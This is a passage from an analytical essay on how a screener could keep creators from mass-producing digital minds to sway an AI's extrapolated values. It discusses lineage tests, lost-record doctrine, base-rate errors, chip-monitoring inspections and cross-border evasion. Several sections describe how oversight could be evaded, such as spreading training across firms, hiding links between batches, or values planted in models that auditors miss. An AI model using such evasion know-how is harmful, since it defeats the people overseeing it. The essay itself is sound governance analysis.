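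The bamboo slips were good evidence because they ruled out the usual innocent explanation, that both teams had trained on the same public data. On their own, they did not rule out distillation, since a model could have learned the characters from MiniCPM's answers. The matching structure and code made direct copying more likely. But the apology settled the dispute, and a screener cannot count on an apology from a firm that stands to lose 100,000 votes.

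### When nearly everyone is related

Even perfect lineage tests could not separate the minds that somebody made to shift the result from the rest if most makers of digital minds started from a few existing base models. Almost every digital mind would then be related to many others.

Suppose 300,000 minds descend from one open base model. They include the companion firm's 100,000 companions, the hospital's 50,000 nurses, and 150,000 tutors, translators and other minds from hundreds of makers. If the screener excludes every relative of the companions, 200,000 minds are also shut out because of a plan they had no part in. If the screener counts the family once, all 300,000 share a single vote. If the screener ignores such distant kinship, the companions are admitted with everyone else.

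Qiu and colleagues' sample of models gives some idea of how concentrated ancestry is today. It contains 377 derived models and the 78 models they came from. No single ancestor dominates, since the most popular had 28 descendants. But some of the 78 belong to the same family. For instance, one Qwen model and its instruction-tuned version appear as two ancestors. The sample also leaves out larger models and any without a declared parent, so it cannot show what proportion of all models are related, let alone how many future minds would be.

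A screener could use degrees of kinship, discounting close copies heavily and distant relatives hardly at all, much as the law treats siblings differently from fourth cousins. This requires a measure of kinship, and the available measures have problems.

A generation count is easy to manipulate. The companion firm could put its model through ten trivial rounds of fine-tuning, and the companions would then be ten generations from the base but little changed. Another developer might transform a model completely in one long round.

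Measuring similarity avoids this problem but often ranks unrelated models as closer than related ones. On Wu and colleagues' scale, one Qwen base model and its chat version score 0.81, while a Llama base model and the distilled model that DeepSeek made from it score 0.29. Some pairs of Pythia models, which share no weights, score as high as 0.51. A cutoff of 0.4 would group those Pythia models together and miss the link between the Llama model and its distilled version.

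Suppose a screener did have a reliable measure. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent answers a set of related answers is worth. If *n* answers have an average correlation of *r*, they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent answers. For 100,000 companions with a correlation of only 0.01, this comes to about 100. If the screener measures 0.02 instead, it is about 50. In a large family, the result is close to 1/*r* however many members there are, so a small error in measuring kinship matters more than the number of minds.

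A deeper problem is that this formula suits a survey, where a second answer from the same household adds little information about the country. But members of an extrapolation base are included partly because the AI's actions will affect them, and a second nurse has her own life to lose even if she agrees with the first about everything. The formula would also discount humans. A million people whose values had an average correlation of 0.001 would count as about 1,000.

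Another version of the reply drops kinship and groups minds by the similarity of their values. This would catch a movement that commissions V-holding minds from unrelated developers, which a lineage test misses. But a rule that discounts agreement would weaken every majority, including an honest one. The 480,000 humans who hold V would lose influence for holding it. Applying the rule only to digital minds would spare the humans, but it would treat minds with the same values differently because of how they came to exist. The rule would also be easy to evade, since the companion firm could vary its companions' tastes in music, religion and sport while keeping V in all of them.

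The most promising version combines ancestry with values. For a dispute about V, the screener could group minds by their most recent shared ancestor that already held V. The companions would form one group, because they are copies of one V-holding model. The nurses would form another if they acquired V separately, even though both come from the same base. The companions that 250 strangers made from the studio's published model would also form a single group, whatever the strangers intended. This addresses the worry that one decision about values could produce thousands of votes.

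A fingerprint may identify the shared base, but to apply this rule the screener also needs to know when V appeared, which requires saved checkpoints or older versions. Even then, the rule would discount the nurses, whose maker had no political aim. And if a popular base model already held V, perhaps because most of its training text favoured V, nearly all its descendants would be back in one group.

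### How much would carry over to emulations

Nobody has an emulation of a human brain to test, so we can only infer an answer from how emulations would differ from language models.

The training-order test would probably not apply to a brain emulation. It depends on a developer shuffling a known list of texts, but a person's experiences don't come in random order and nobody keeps a complete list of them. An emulation might later be trained on some shuffled material, but the test could then at most reveal a connection to that training, not to the original brain.

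Comparing two emulations directly should work better. Brains differ in a huge number of small details, so two emulations that share those details almost certainly come from the same scan. A copy would match exactly at first, then gradually change as it learned. Nobody knows how long the match would remain recognisable or how well it would survive deliberate editing.

Shared education would complicate answer-based tests of emulations, as it does for language models. People who grew up in the same town and went to the same school share many beliefs, including mistaken ones, without being copies. Private memories would be more useful. If two emulations remember the same unspoken thought from a particular afternoon, they probably come from the same person, as the bamboo slips pointed to one source of data. But someone could have copied the memory from one emulation into the other.

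The common-ancestor objection would be weaker at first, because emulations of different people would start as separate families with no shared base model. It could grow stronger again if employers mostly copied a few especially productive people, though a screener could then identify each family with some confidence.

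## Deciding when records are missing or the evidence is weak

A screener may finish an investigation without an answer. Suppose the companion firm's training record is gone, a fingerprint shows only that the companions share a popular base model with many other minds, and the directors deny any interest in V. The screener must still admit the companions to the extrapolation base or leave them out. Either way, a mistake may harm someone who did nothing wrong.

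### Why records go missing

The reason a record is missing determines how suspicious its absence is. The strangers who each made 200 companions from the studio's published model probably never kept records, because nobody asked them to. A careful firm can lose its files in a fire or a bankruptcy. Another firm may have complete records but withhold them as trade secrets. The screener can then offer to examine them on a closed computer cluster, as Shavit suggests, and refusing that offer is more suspicious than refusing to publish. A manipulator may have deleted the files to hide a plan. If a base model is older than any duty to keep records, its developer broke no rule by keeping none.

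Outsiders often can't tell which explanation is true. Authors who are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement want to know why it deleted two training datasets, Books1 and Books2. In a filing in *In Re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), they allege that the data came from Library Genesis, a pirate library, and that OpenAI called the datasets "LibGen1" and "LibGen2" internally. According to Legal Reader, OpenAI deleted them in 2022, a year before it faced any copyright suit, and at first gave "non-use" as the reason. It later claimed that its reasons were confidential between it and its lawyers. A judge ordered OpenAI to disclose its discussions about the deletion, but MLex's *OpenAI discussions about deleting pirated books deemed privileged by US judge* (2026) reports that another judge reversed the order that February.

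The deletion could have been an ordinary clear-out or an attempt to remove evidence before anybody sued. The authors stress that OpenAI says it has never deleted any other training dataset, which makes a routine clear-out less likely but still possible. A screener could face the same problem, with the data gone and the explanation legally protected from disclosure.

### How courts treat lost evidence

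American federal courts apply Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure when a party to a lawsuit loses electronic information. The lawyer Thomas Allman sets out its conditions in *Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017). The party must have had a duty to preserve the information because it was already in a lawsuit or could reasonably foresee one. It must have failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the information, and the information must be impossible to restore or replace from another source. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures no more severe than necessary to repair the harm.

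The court can go further only if the party lost the information with "intent to deprive" the other side of its use in the case. It may then presume that the information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, tell a jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the case against that party. Neither gross carelessness nor deliberate deletion for another reason is enough.

The rule requires intent because someone who destroys a document to keep it from an opponent probably expects it to be damaging, while someone who loses one by accident may not know what it contains. According to the official note to the rule, which the Utah Courts (2017) quote in a record of a committee meeting, information lost through negligence may have favoured either side. As evidence of purpose, an accidental loss has a likelihood ratio of 1 if honest and manipulative firms are equally careless.

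Courts usually have to infer intent from circumstances. *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement* (Allman, 2024) lists these as the timing and method of the deletion, why some evidence survived, and any policy on keeping records. In one case, an executive at the headset maker Plantronics deleted an unknown number of emails and urged others to do the same. The court fined the company $3 million and told the jury it could presume the emails would have harmed the company's case. In another case, the court found no intent because inattention was just as likely.

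If the companion firm deleted only its messages about V, a week after someone announced the AI's count, a screener could reasonably presume the messages were damaging. That presumption would be much weaker if the firm had always deleted all its messages after 90 days.

This approach requires a screener who cannot establish why the firm made the companions to find out why it deleted its files. This may be easier, since a deletion is one act with a date and often a known author, but a careful manipulator can disguise it as routine.

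A screener could not simply adopt the court rule, because that rule requires people to preserve evidence only when a lawsuit is foreseeable. A firm that made its minds before anybody proposed screening them had no such duty. Allman notes that a separate legal duty to keep records does not automatically create a duty to the other side in a lawsuit. A screening law would therefore have to specify which records creators must keep, and for how long.

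The milder measures may be more useful. One court barred a party from offering testimony about what people had seen in a missing section of video. Similarly, a screener could refuse to hear the directors' account of a sales forecast they had lost. But the companions may need that account to show that the firm would have made them anyway, and excluding it would then penalize them for the firm's carelessness.

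### When the mind never held the records

Courts have faced a similar problem with evidence that neither side controlled. Kenneth Adkins, a prisoner in Michigan, sued a guard, Basil Wolever, for allegedly yanking his handcuffed hands through a slot in his cell door. A prison inspector had watched video of the area, but officials later could not find it. Adkins wanted the jury to presume that the video would have supported him. In *Adkins v. Wolever* (2009), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, said that Wolever "might be right" to object if he had no control over the evidence, and sent the question back to the trial court.

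The trial court refused the presumption. eDiscovery Law's *Adkins v. Wolever* (2012) reports that the appeals court upheld the refusal, despite concern that it would leave prisons free to destroy footage.

A companion is in Wolever's position because it had no control over the firm's files. But if missing files never count against the minds, a firm can protect a manipulative batch by deleting the files. Protecting Wolever disadvantaged Adkins, just as protecting the companions would disadvantage the existing members of the base, whose values V would outweigh. Those members did not control the files either.

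The strongest legal argument for the companions comes from *Weber v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Co* (1972), a case about children. Henry Stokes died of a work injury in Louisiana, leaving four children from his marriage and two with a woman he lived with but could not legally marry. State law ranked the other two behind the four for compensation, and those two received nothing. The U.S. Supreme Court found this unconstitutional. Justice Powell wrote that legal burdens should bear some relationship to individual responsibility, and that no child is responsible for his birth. He called penalising the child an unjust and ineffectual way to deter the parent.

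The point about injustice applies fully to a blameless companion, which did not choose its maker, but the point about deterrence does not apply. Powell thought the risk of a future child missing a compensation payment would not stop anyone from having an affair. The companion firm, however, made its surplus minds for their weight in the base, so excluding them removes its reason for making more. A screener who excludes them must therefore defend a penalty that deters the firm by falling on innocent minds.

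Powell also recognised that states often draw arbitrary lines in compensation schemes to avoid difficult problems of proof, and said his ruling would not make those problems harder. A screener needs similar rules for cases where there is too little evidence to decide.

### Three presumptions

Under an admission presumption, the screener admits a mind unless someone shows that its creator made it to shift the combined values. This favours new minds, including those made for that purpose, and harms existing members whenever nobody can prove such a plan. It also rewards creators who keep few records and delete them early.

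Under an exclusion presumption, the screener leaves a mind out unless someone shows that its origin was clean. This favours existing members and large firms that can afford lawyers and audits. A hobbyist's companion would stay out, and so would an emulation whose scanning company had gone bankrupt. Creators would keep more records, but some would forge them. The standard may also be impossible to meet, because no file can prove that nobody had a secret motive. Screeners would have to accept a fixed set of documents instead, which manipulators would learn to produce.

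Under a record-keeping presumption, the screener excludes a mind for missing records only if its creator was required to keep them and didn't. In all other cases, the screener admits the mind unless someone proves manipulation. The closest legal model is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.* (1946). Workers at a Michigan pottery claimed pay for time spent walking to their benches and preparing for work. The law required the employer to keep records of working hours, but the employer's time clocks did not show how long people had worked.

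The justices decided that workers in this position had to show only that they had done unpaid work and provide enough evidence to reasonably estimate how much. The employer then had to produce better evidence or accept an approximate award. The justices reasoned that a stricter rule would reward employers for failing to keep records. Willett's opinion for a federal appeals court in *United States Department of Labor v. Five Star Automatic Fire Protection* (2021) still described this approach.

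The concern about rewarding bad record-keeping applies directly to the companion firm. But in the pottery case, the pottery had to pay because it had failed to keep the records, and the workers, who did not have them, got the benefit of the doubt. Companions are more like the workers, so the case supports fining the firm better than it supports excluding the companions.

The ruling also required the workers to prove that they had done some unpaid work, and relaxed only the proof of how much. A screener could apply the same limit. If messages prove that the directors made some companions to help V, but the production orders are missing, the screener could estimate the surplus from sales data and let a representative of the companions offer a better figure. Without any evidence of a plan, the screener could not presume one just because production orders were missing.

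A record-keeping presumption favours minds made before the duty began or in countries without one. It encourages creators to keep good records, but also to rush to make minds before the starting date. It also gives creators a dangerous power over minds they have already made. If the firm's companions came to reject V after a few years, the firm could have them excluded by losing its files. Creators should therefore have to deposit a copy of their records with an independent body before starting a mind, and the mind should be free to prove its origin by other evidence. With those protections, this presumption seems the least bad of the three for new minds, though an admission presumption is fairer for older ones.

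### When most flagged minds are innocent

A test can be fairly accurate and still be wrong about most of the minds it flags. Suppose 1,000,000 minds apply to join the base, and creators made 20,000 of them (2%) to shift the result. Suppose also that a test catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured them.

The test flags 16,000 manipulative minds and 49,000 others, so only about 25% of its flags are correct. It also misses 4,000 manipulative minds. Most of the flags are wrong because innocent applicants outnumber manipulative ones by 49 to 1. If 20% of the applicants were manipulative, 80% of the same test's flags would be correct.

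The test is still informative, since only 0.4% of the minds that pass are manipulative, compared with 2% of all applicants. But excluding every flagged mind would shut out three non-manipulative minds for each manipulative one.

Those mistakes could distort the combined values more than the manipulation would have. Suppose all 20,000 manipulative minds hold V, and the test treats holding V as a warning sign. Many of the 49,000 innocent minds it flags would probably hold V too. If more than 20,000 of them do and they are excluded, V loses more legitimate weight than the manipulators tried to add to it. Opponents of V would then have a reason to lobby for this test.

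Applying a second test with the same error rates only to the flagged minds would exclude 12,800 manipulative minds and 2,450 innocent ones. About 84% of the exclusions would then be correct, but the number of manipulative minds admitted would rise to 7,200. The calculation also assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, which is unlikely if both rely on the same burst of production before the count.

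### Judging batches and creators

Suppose instead that the 1,000,000 applicants arrive in 1,000 batches of 1,000, and that 20 batches are manipulative. If the screener tests each batch once, the expected totals are the same, with 16 manipulative batches caught and 49 innocent ones wrongly flagged. But each mistake now affects 1,000 minds. If a single creator made all 20,000 manipulative minds and the screener judges them together, there is a one-in-five chance that all 20,000 get in.

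Judging by batch can also make the test much more accurate. Suppose the screener tests ten minds from each batch and excludes the batch if the test flags at least four. If the test's errors are independent across minds, this rule catches about 99.9% of manipulative batches and wrongly excludes about 0.1% of the others, or roughly one innocent batch. But minds from the same batch usually share whatever caused the test to err, so the real gain would be smaller.

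The base rate may change too. Suppose 10,000 creators made the applicants, and one of them made all 20,000 manipulative minds. Then 2% of the minds are manipulative, but only 0.01% of the creators are. Applying the test to creators would wrongly flag about 500 honest ones. Knowing how many minds each creator made would help the screener, because the honest creators made an average of 98 each. But a manipulator who expected this would spread the work among many firms.

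The main advantage of judging batches or creators is that the screener can investigate them properly. A screener can read the files behind 65 flagged batches but probably can't investigate 65,000 minds separately. A flag from a test this weak should start an investigation, and exclusion should depend on what the screener finds.

### How sure a screener should be

Let *p* be the probability that a creator made a mind to shift the result. Let *E* be the cost of a false exclusion and *I* the cost of a false inclusion. Excluding the mind is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*E*. Admitting it is a mistake with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *pI*. Excluding it therefore has the lower expected cost when

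*pI* > (1 − *p*)*E*

which is the same as

*p* > *E* / (*E* + *I*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the screener should exclude a mind when *p* is above 50%. If a false exclusion is nine times as bad as a false inclusion, the threshold is 90%. In the base-rate example, a flagged mind has a 25% chance of being manipulative, so excluding it on that evidence makes sense only if a false inclusion is more than about three times as bad as a false exclusion. In the companion firm example, *p* was 56%, which is enough to exclude the mind if the two mistakes are equally bad, but not if a false exclusion is twice as bad, because the threshold is then 67%.

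A screener who cared only about an accurate total might treat the two errors as equally bad, since leaving out one legitimate holder of V distorts the total as much as adding one illegitimate holder. But the excluded mind also loses its say over its own future. That loss is greatest if exclusion is permanent, if no law protects the mind in other ways, and if few members of the base share its interests. It is smaller if the exclusion lasts a month and the AI decides nothing important in that time.

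A false inclusion also does more harm than one misplaced vote if its success encourages others to try the same thing. It matters more when the extra minds decide the result, as the companion firm's did. But wrongly excluding honest minds can decide a close result too, so a screener who raised only *I* whenever the result was close would be strictest with new minds just when their values mattered most.

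Those who choose the two costs will often have an interest in the answer. Existing members lose influence when new minds join, so they have a reason to exaggerate *I*, while firms that sell minds have a reason to understate it. Fixing the ratio before anyone knows which minds will apply or what they will value would be fairer. Bostrom and Shulman similarly argue that rival partisans in factual disputes can agree to support more accurate methods before they know which side the findings will favour.

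The formula can't determine how much a blameless mind's loss matters, but using it requires a screener to state a judgement that a phrase such as "sufficient evidence" would hide. Anyone who excludes minds at 60% is treating a false inclusion as at least two-thirds as bad as a false exclusion, and others can challenge that weighting.

### Why partial weight does not solve the problem

The screener could give each mind a weight of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the mind is manipulative, instead of admitting or excluding it outright. A mind with a 25% chance of being manipulative would count as three-quarters of a member. This avoids treating two minds very differently because their probabilities fall just either side of a threshold. If the probabilities are accurate, the total weight equals the expected number of innocent minds.

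A manipulator can make up for any fixed discount on each mind's vote by creating more minds. If a screener thinks each of 1,000,000 minds is 99% likely to be manipulative, their votes still have a combined weight of 10,000. Among the 1,000,000 humans in the companion example, V needs slightly more than 40,000 extra votes for a majority. Just over 4 million minds would provide them at a 99% discount, and just over 40 million at 99.9%. Where copying is cheap, the discount may only increase the number of minds a manipulator needs, without preventing a majority.

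The figure of 10,000 may be wrong in a more basic way. If the million minds come from one batch, either all of them are manipulative and should get no votes, or none are and they should get 1,000,000, so 10,000 is wrong either way. Such errors might average out over many separate decisions about different batches, but not for an AI that counts only once.

A threshold deals with the most suspicious minds but can fail badly for minds just below it. The table gives the total weight of 1,000,000 minds under three rules, with a threshold of 90%.

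| Probability of manipulation | Threshold only | Discount only | Discount below the threshold, nothing above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 89% | 1,000,000 | 110,000 | 110,000 |
| 99% | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |

The combined rule does best overall, but at 89% it still gives the batch almost three times the weight V needs. To keep large numbers from outweighing the discount, the screener would also have to cap the total weight of each batch or family, whatever the probability. The manipulator's best response would then be to hide the connections between batches.

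### Appeals, provisional status and later review

A screener may not need to resolve every doubtful case before the AI acts. The AI could run the extrapolation with and without the flagged minds. If it would do the same thing either way, the screener can resolve those cases later. If the results differ, the AI could postpone the decision or choose a reversible option. Bostrom and Shulman recommend avoiding too many permanent choices early on, and uncertainty about who belongs in the base is a good reason to follow that advice.

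Provisional status would extend this to individual minds. Until the investigation ends, a flagged mind might count when the AI makes reversible decisions, but not permanent ones. It should have no say in the rules for its own admission, since 100,000 provisional companions could otherwise vote themselves in. The arrangement protects flagged minds only if the AI delays permanent decisions until the investigation ends, because a mind that wins its case after everything important has been settled gains very little.

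Appeals could correct many mistakes. Suppose all 65,000 flagged minds appeal, and appeals clear 90% of the innocent ones and 10% of the manipulative ones. That would clear 44,100 innocent minds and 1,600 manipulative ones. About 75% of the 19,300 still excluded would be manipulative, compared with 25% of all those flagged. Appeals would need new evidence to be this accurate.

Identical companions could share one appeal, but someone has to bring it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the largest AI organisations appoint someone to represent the interests of digital minds. An employee of the companion firm would be a poor choice, because the firm might rather abandon the companions than open its files. The companions need a representative whom the firm does not pay and who has the power to demand its records.

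Later review also depends on someone keeping the evidence. For the most advanced current AIs, Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing enough information to reconstruct them, mainly so that people could later revive them and improve their lives. If storing a system's complete final state costs too much, its trained model, training data, random seeds and later inputs might be enough to recreate that state exactly. They suggest spending about 0.1% of the budget on such storage may be reasonable. The same files would also let a future screener repeat the training or apply a better ancestry test.

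They also argue that AIs restricted for public safety may deserve compensation once the danger has passed. A blameless mind that a screener excluded would have a similar claim, but compensation could not restore its influence over decisions the AI had already made.

Later evidence may also show that admitted minds were manipulative. If a screener could reopen their cases at any time, political rivals could keep them under constant threat of removal. One solution would be to set a time limit on removing admitted minds but not on readmitting excluded ones. A manipulator could then try to hide the evidence until the limit expired, so the period should begin only when the creator has handed over all the records it was required to keep.

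## What it would take to enforce purpose and lineage tests

Besides good methods, a screener who investigates the companion firm needs someone to know which computers can train and run minds, and needs creators to start keeping records before training begins. Both sides must trust the inspector. The rules also have to reach firms in other countries, and creators who break them must expect to end up worse off. In late 2026, governments and developers have parts of such a system, but they built or designed most of those parts to control dangerous AI.

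### Covering the hardware

Bostrom and Shulman argue that society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including privately owned computers, because someone could otherwise create, imprison or mistreat minds in secret. A screener needs a little less oversight than this, because minds will usually have to come forward to be counted, so the screener does not have to search for them. But the screener has to know whether the history they bring is complete, which is hard if nobody was watching the machines on which their maker trained and copied them.

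Shavit's 2023 paper proposes that governments monitor large training runs through chip logs and random inspections. Both depend on a directory of who owns each chip, since developers could otherwise train on chips the inspectors don't know about. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, so Shavit thought an international group of governments could count the chips as they left the factory and track each one to its owner.

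How many chips the inspectors must check depends on the size of the training run they want to catch. For a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end, Shavit's formula comes to roughly

inspections per year ≈ 885 × *C* / *d*

where *C* is the number of chips in the world and *d* is the number of days the run would take on a single chip. With 10 million chips of the kind on sale in 2023, a run of about 10²⁵ operations requires some 77,000 inspections a year. If the chips are three times as fast, *d* falls to a third and the inspections triple, which is how Shavit arrives at 232 inspectors.

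Smaller runs are much harder to catch. Catching a run the size of the one that trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would require about 2.4 million inspections a year on the 2023 chips, or about 2,400 inspectors at Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips each per year. For a fine-tuning run of 1,000 hours on one chip, the formula gives more than 200 million inspections a year, or about 21 for every chip.

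Giving an existing model a political opinion may take far less than 1,000 hours. The 100 steps of fine-tuning that Xia and colleagues audited took about six minutes, and anyone can repeat a step of *OPEN-1B*'s training on a consumer graphics card. Shavit expected a change of this kind, and wrote that policing models of a given ability would take more inspections as chips and algorithms improved. The hope was that the most worrying runs would always be among the largest. That is plausible for models that could help someone build a weapon, but a companion counts if it is a mind, even if it is not among the most capable models in the world.

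The design has other gaps that matter more to a screener than to a weapons inspector. By 2023, manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to find them. Chips for training AI are also used for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell the two uses apart. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that owners had agreed to have monitored. Once a model exists, anyone with its weights can copy them undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. Shavit sets that problem aside, but the companion firm gets from one V-holding mind to 100,000 by copying.

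Monitoring might still help to count copies in data centres. Shavit suggests in a footnote that chips could log the weights of models they run in much the same way as those of models they train. A firm's claim to have started 60,000 companions in March could then be checked against the logs. The logs would not cover companions running on customers' own machines. Some chips may already have suitable security features, and American export controls give governments a reason to track where chips go, but the logging and the worldwide directory are still proposals.

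### Records that begin before training

A training record is much harder to fake if the developer commits to it in advance. Lawmakers in Europe, California and Illinois have made developers record or disclose information about their models, though none of them were considering digital minds.

The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* dates their duties from 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The main provision, set out in the Commission's *Article 53*, requires a provider to document how it trained and tested a model and to give this technical documentation to the Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. The provider must also publish a summary of the training content.

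The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the Act's original list of what technical documentation must contain in *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*. The list comes closer to a question about purpose than anything in the two American laws. The provider must state the tasks it intends the model to perform, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what it designed the model to optimise for. It must also describe where the training data came from and how it selected them.

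These answers would help a screener, mainly by putting the companion firm's account on record. If the firm told the AI Office that it had tuned its model for pleasant conversation, but a director's message from the same month described the companions as votes, the firm would struggle to explain the contradiction. But the firm could also truthfully write "companionship", since it did sell 60,000 companions. The list has no entry for how many copies a provider plans to make, or for what it hopes they will achieve outside the product.

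The list has no entry for ancestry either. A provider might name a parent model when describing the training process, or a teacher model when describing the source of its data, but no item specifically requires this. The provider of an openly released model can skip the technical documentation unless the Act classes the model as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* confirms that such a provider must still publish the summary. For the companions that 250 strangers made from the studio's published model, the technical documentation might therefore never have existed.

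Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* gives the text of California's law on training data. Since January 2026, the law has applied to generative AI systems released from 2022 onwards and offered to Californians, even for free. The developer must post a high-level summary of its datasets on its website, covering twelve items that include the datasets' sources or owners, how they further the system's intended purpose, and when the developer first used them. The date of first use could help a screener directly. If the companion firm first used its political essays a week after somebody announced the AI's count, it would have to post a date that would give a screener reason to ask why.

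"Intended purpose" here means what the system is for, so a developer can answer without mentioning any wish to shift the combined values. The developer must also disclose whether it used synthetic (computer-generated) data, but not which model generated the data, so a student model's teacher could stay anonymous. No item covers the base model, and the section does not require anyone to check the summary.

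Illinois's new law on the most powerful AI models generally follows those of California and New York, but only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement begins in 2028 and covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. This would exclude the companion firm unless it was very large.

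The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to assess whether the developer has followed the Act's rules on managing catastrophic risk, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, rather than the model's purpose or lineage. Developers must publish a model's intended uses, but not the values they gave it or the names of earlier models it was built from. They may still need to find out how much computing went into an earlier model, because the Act counts the computing used for the original training run together with any later fine-tuning.

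One provision would be more useful for tracing a creator. From 2027, a large, privately held developer must identify everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. That threshold is much lower than the 25% in British company law. The provision would still miss the founder, who funded the studio's companions without owning any part of the studio.

It is too early to tell how well any of these laws works. The Commission has had enforcement powers for only months, the first Illinois audits are more than a year away, and California relies on developers to describe their own data. A screener should not assume that a document is complete because a law required it.

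Legislators could fill the gap on ancestry fairly easily by requiring every developer to register, before training, the hash of the model it starts from and of any model that generated its training data. Requiring developers to register their purpose too would achieve much less, since a manipulator would write something harmless. Legislators would do better to make firms keep the documents that reveal purpose indirectly, such as sales forecasts, production orders and board papers.

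### An inspector whom both sides can trust

Somebody has to compare these records with what is on the machines. That raises a serious privacy objection to the claim that society must govern all hardware able to house minds. Shavit left personal computers out of the 2023 proposal partly for this reason, calling such policing "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

Bostrom and Shulman are concerned with a different danger, the abuse of digital minds. They compare inspecting computers to the work of child protection services, and most people accept that officials may sometimes enter a home to rescue a child. That argument is strong when a mind may be suffering on somebody's laptop, but weaker when the authorities only want to know whether the laptop's owner made a companion for political reasons. Screeners would then be using powers meant for rescuing victims for a much less urgent purpose.

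They answer the worry about privacy with a digital inspector that would report any crime and then discard its memories. Its source code could be public, so everyone could verify how it worked.

This would deal with leaks, but not with every objection to being searched. Elsewhere in the same work, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an AI might violate someone's privacy merely by thinking, for instance by working out that person's inner thoughts from their public behaviour. If so, the inspector does harm by reading the files, even if it forgets them afterwards. The objection is stronger when minds run on the hardware, since some of the files may be their private thoughts.

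Publishing the code also creates a problem similar to one Bostrom and Shulman discuss for "treaty bots", AI systems that would enforce agreements between parties who distrust each other. If the two sides build the system together, one may hide a flaw that the other cannot find. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less capable side could design it and the more capable side inspect it. For screening, a small regulator might write the inspector and a large AI developer approve it, but the developer would then know exactly what the inspector checks for. Shavit would instead have inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, because a developer is less likely to risk a false record if it can't predict how they will check it.

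One possible compromise is to publish code showing that the inspector sends out only its verdict, while keeping some of its tests secret until after the inspection. Firms would have to accept tests they had not seen, but they would know that their data could not leave.

Forgetting also makes findings harder to appeal. If the inspector reports that the companion firm made its surplus for political reasons and then forgets why it concluded this, the companions can't challenge its reasoning. A report that a prohibited program is running can be checked by looking again, but a finding about purpose depends on how the inspector weighed many pieces of evidence. The inspector should therefore leave a sealed copy of that evidence on the premises or with an independent body, and take away only a hash of it.

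The Illinois audit already resembles this arrangement but uses human auditors. A developer may require the auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or to copy or remove documents. They must still explain their methods and the kind of information they reviewed. Neither party can have a financial interest in the other, and the auditors' pay cannot depend on what they find. The developer must keep the full report until five years after it withdraws the model. A screener would need the underlying evidence as well as the report, and for longer, because an excluded mind might still be appealing its exclusion decades later.

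Nobody has built the digital version. The auditing agents that researchers have tested so far often miss values planted in a model, even though the model's owner cooperated with the tests. An inspector that is itself a digital mind might also want a place in the extrapolation base for itself or its copies, so it would need to pass the same screening as everyone else.

### Reaching across borders

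If one country adopts a strict screen, the companion firm can send its model to another country in minutes. The American laws reach some foreign firms, because California's applies to systems offered to Californians and the Illinois rule on disclosing owners applies to models that anyone develops, deploys or operates in the state. These conditions work for companies that want American customers, but a movement that makes minds only to have them counted needs no customers and can avoid both states.

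Shavit's model for international inspections is the 1970 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities. Countries accept such inspections when they benefit from knowing that their rivals are being inspected too. The same bargain could appeal to governments that fear one another's digital minds. But a government may well be the manipulator, and it could order many firms to contribute a few chips each to one secret project, so that an audit of any single firm would probably find nothing. Shavit proposes sampling from all the world's chips as a single pool, which requires far more inspections and is probably feasible only for the largest training runs.

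Even this would not be enough for a political project that runs on ordinary hardware. Bostrom and Shulman observe that an organisation of selfless minds with one goal could spread across several countries and survive action by any one country. They also prefer multilateral rules, because the most conscientious developers could regulate themselves out of competition if they acted alone.

A screener has an advantage that most regulators lack, because anyone who wants the minds to count must ask for them to be admitted, wherever they are. The screener can refuse to consider a request without a full record. Shavit notes that refusing to cooperate is itself a sign of guilt, as it is in a financial audit. That inference is reasonable for an individual firm, but if a government forbids all its firms to hand over records, the refusal shows nothing about any particular firm, and a diplomatic quarrel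 would shut out honest makers' minds. A presumption against undocumented minds therefore needs an exception for creators whose governments prevented them from complying. Hostile governments could then protect manipulators by forbidding disclosure, so even the power to refuse requests works properly only with some agreement between states.

### Sanctions on creators and sanctions on minds

Suppose the founder who funded the studio values a majority for V at $200 million and has to spend $20 million to get it. Under the Illinois Act, the largest fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. If the minds kept their votes, the founder would treat a fine of that size as a small added cost, even if detection were certain.

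Excluding the minds is a stronger deterrent because it takes away what the founder paid for. Let *B* be the value of the majority to the creator, *C* the cost of making the minds, *F* the fine, and *q* the probability that the screener detects the plan, excludes the minds and collects the fine. A creator who cares only about the expected gain will give up the plan if

*q* > (*B* − *C*) / (*B* + *F*)

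With no fine, the screener would have to catch the founder more than 90% of the time. A fine of $60 million lowers this threshold to about 69%. As *B* grows, the required probability approaches 100% unless the fine grows with it. Influence over a very powerful AI could be worth more to some people than any fine they could pay, so deterrence may fail for the creators who would do the most damage.

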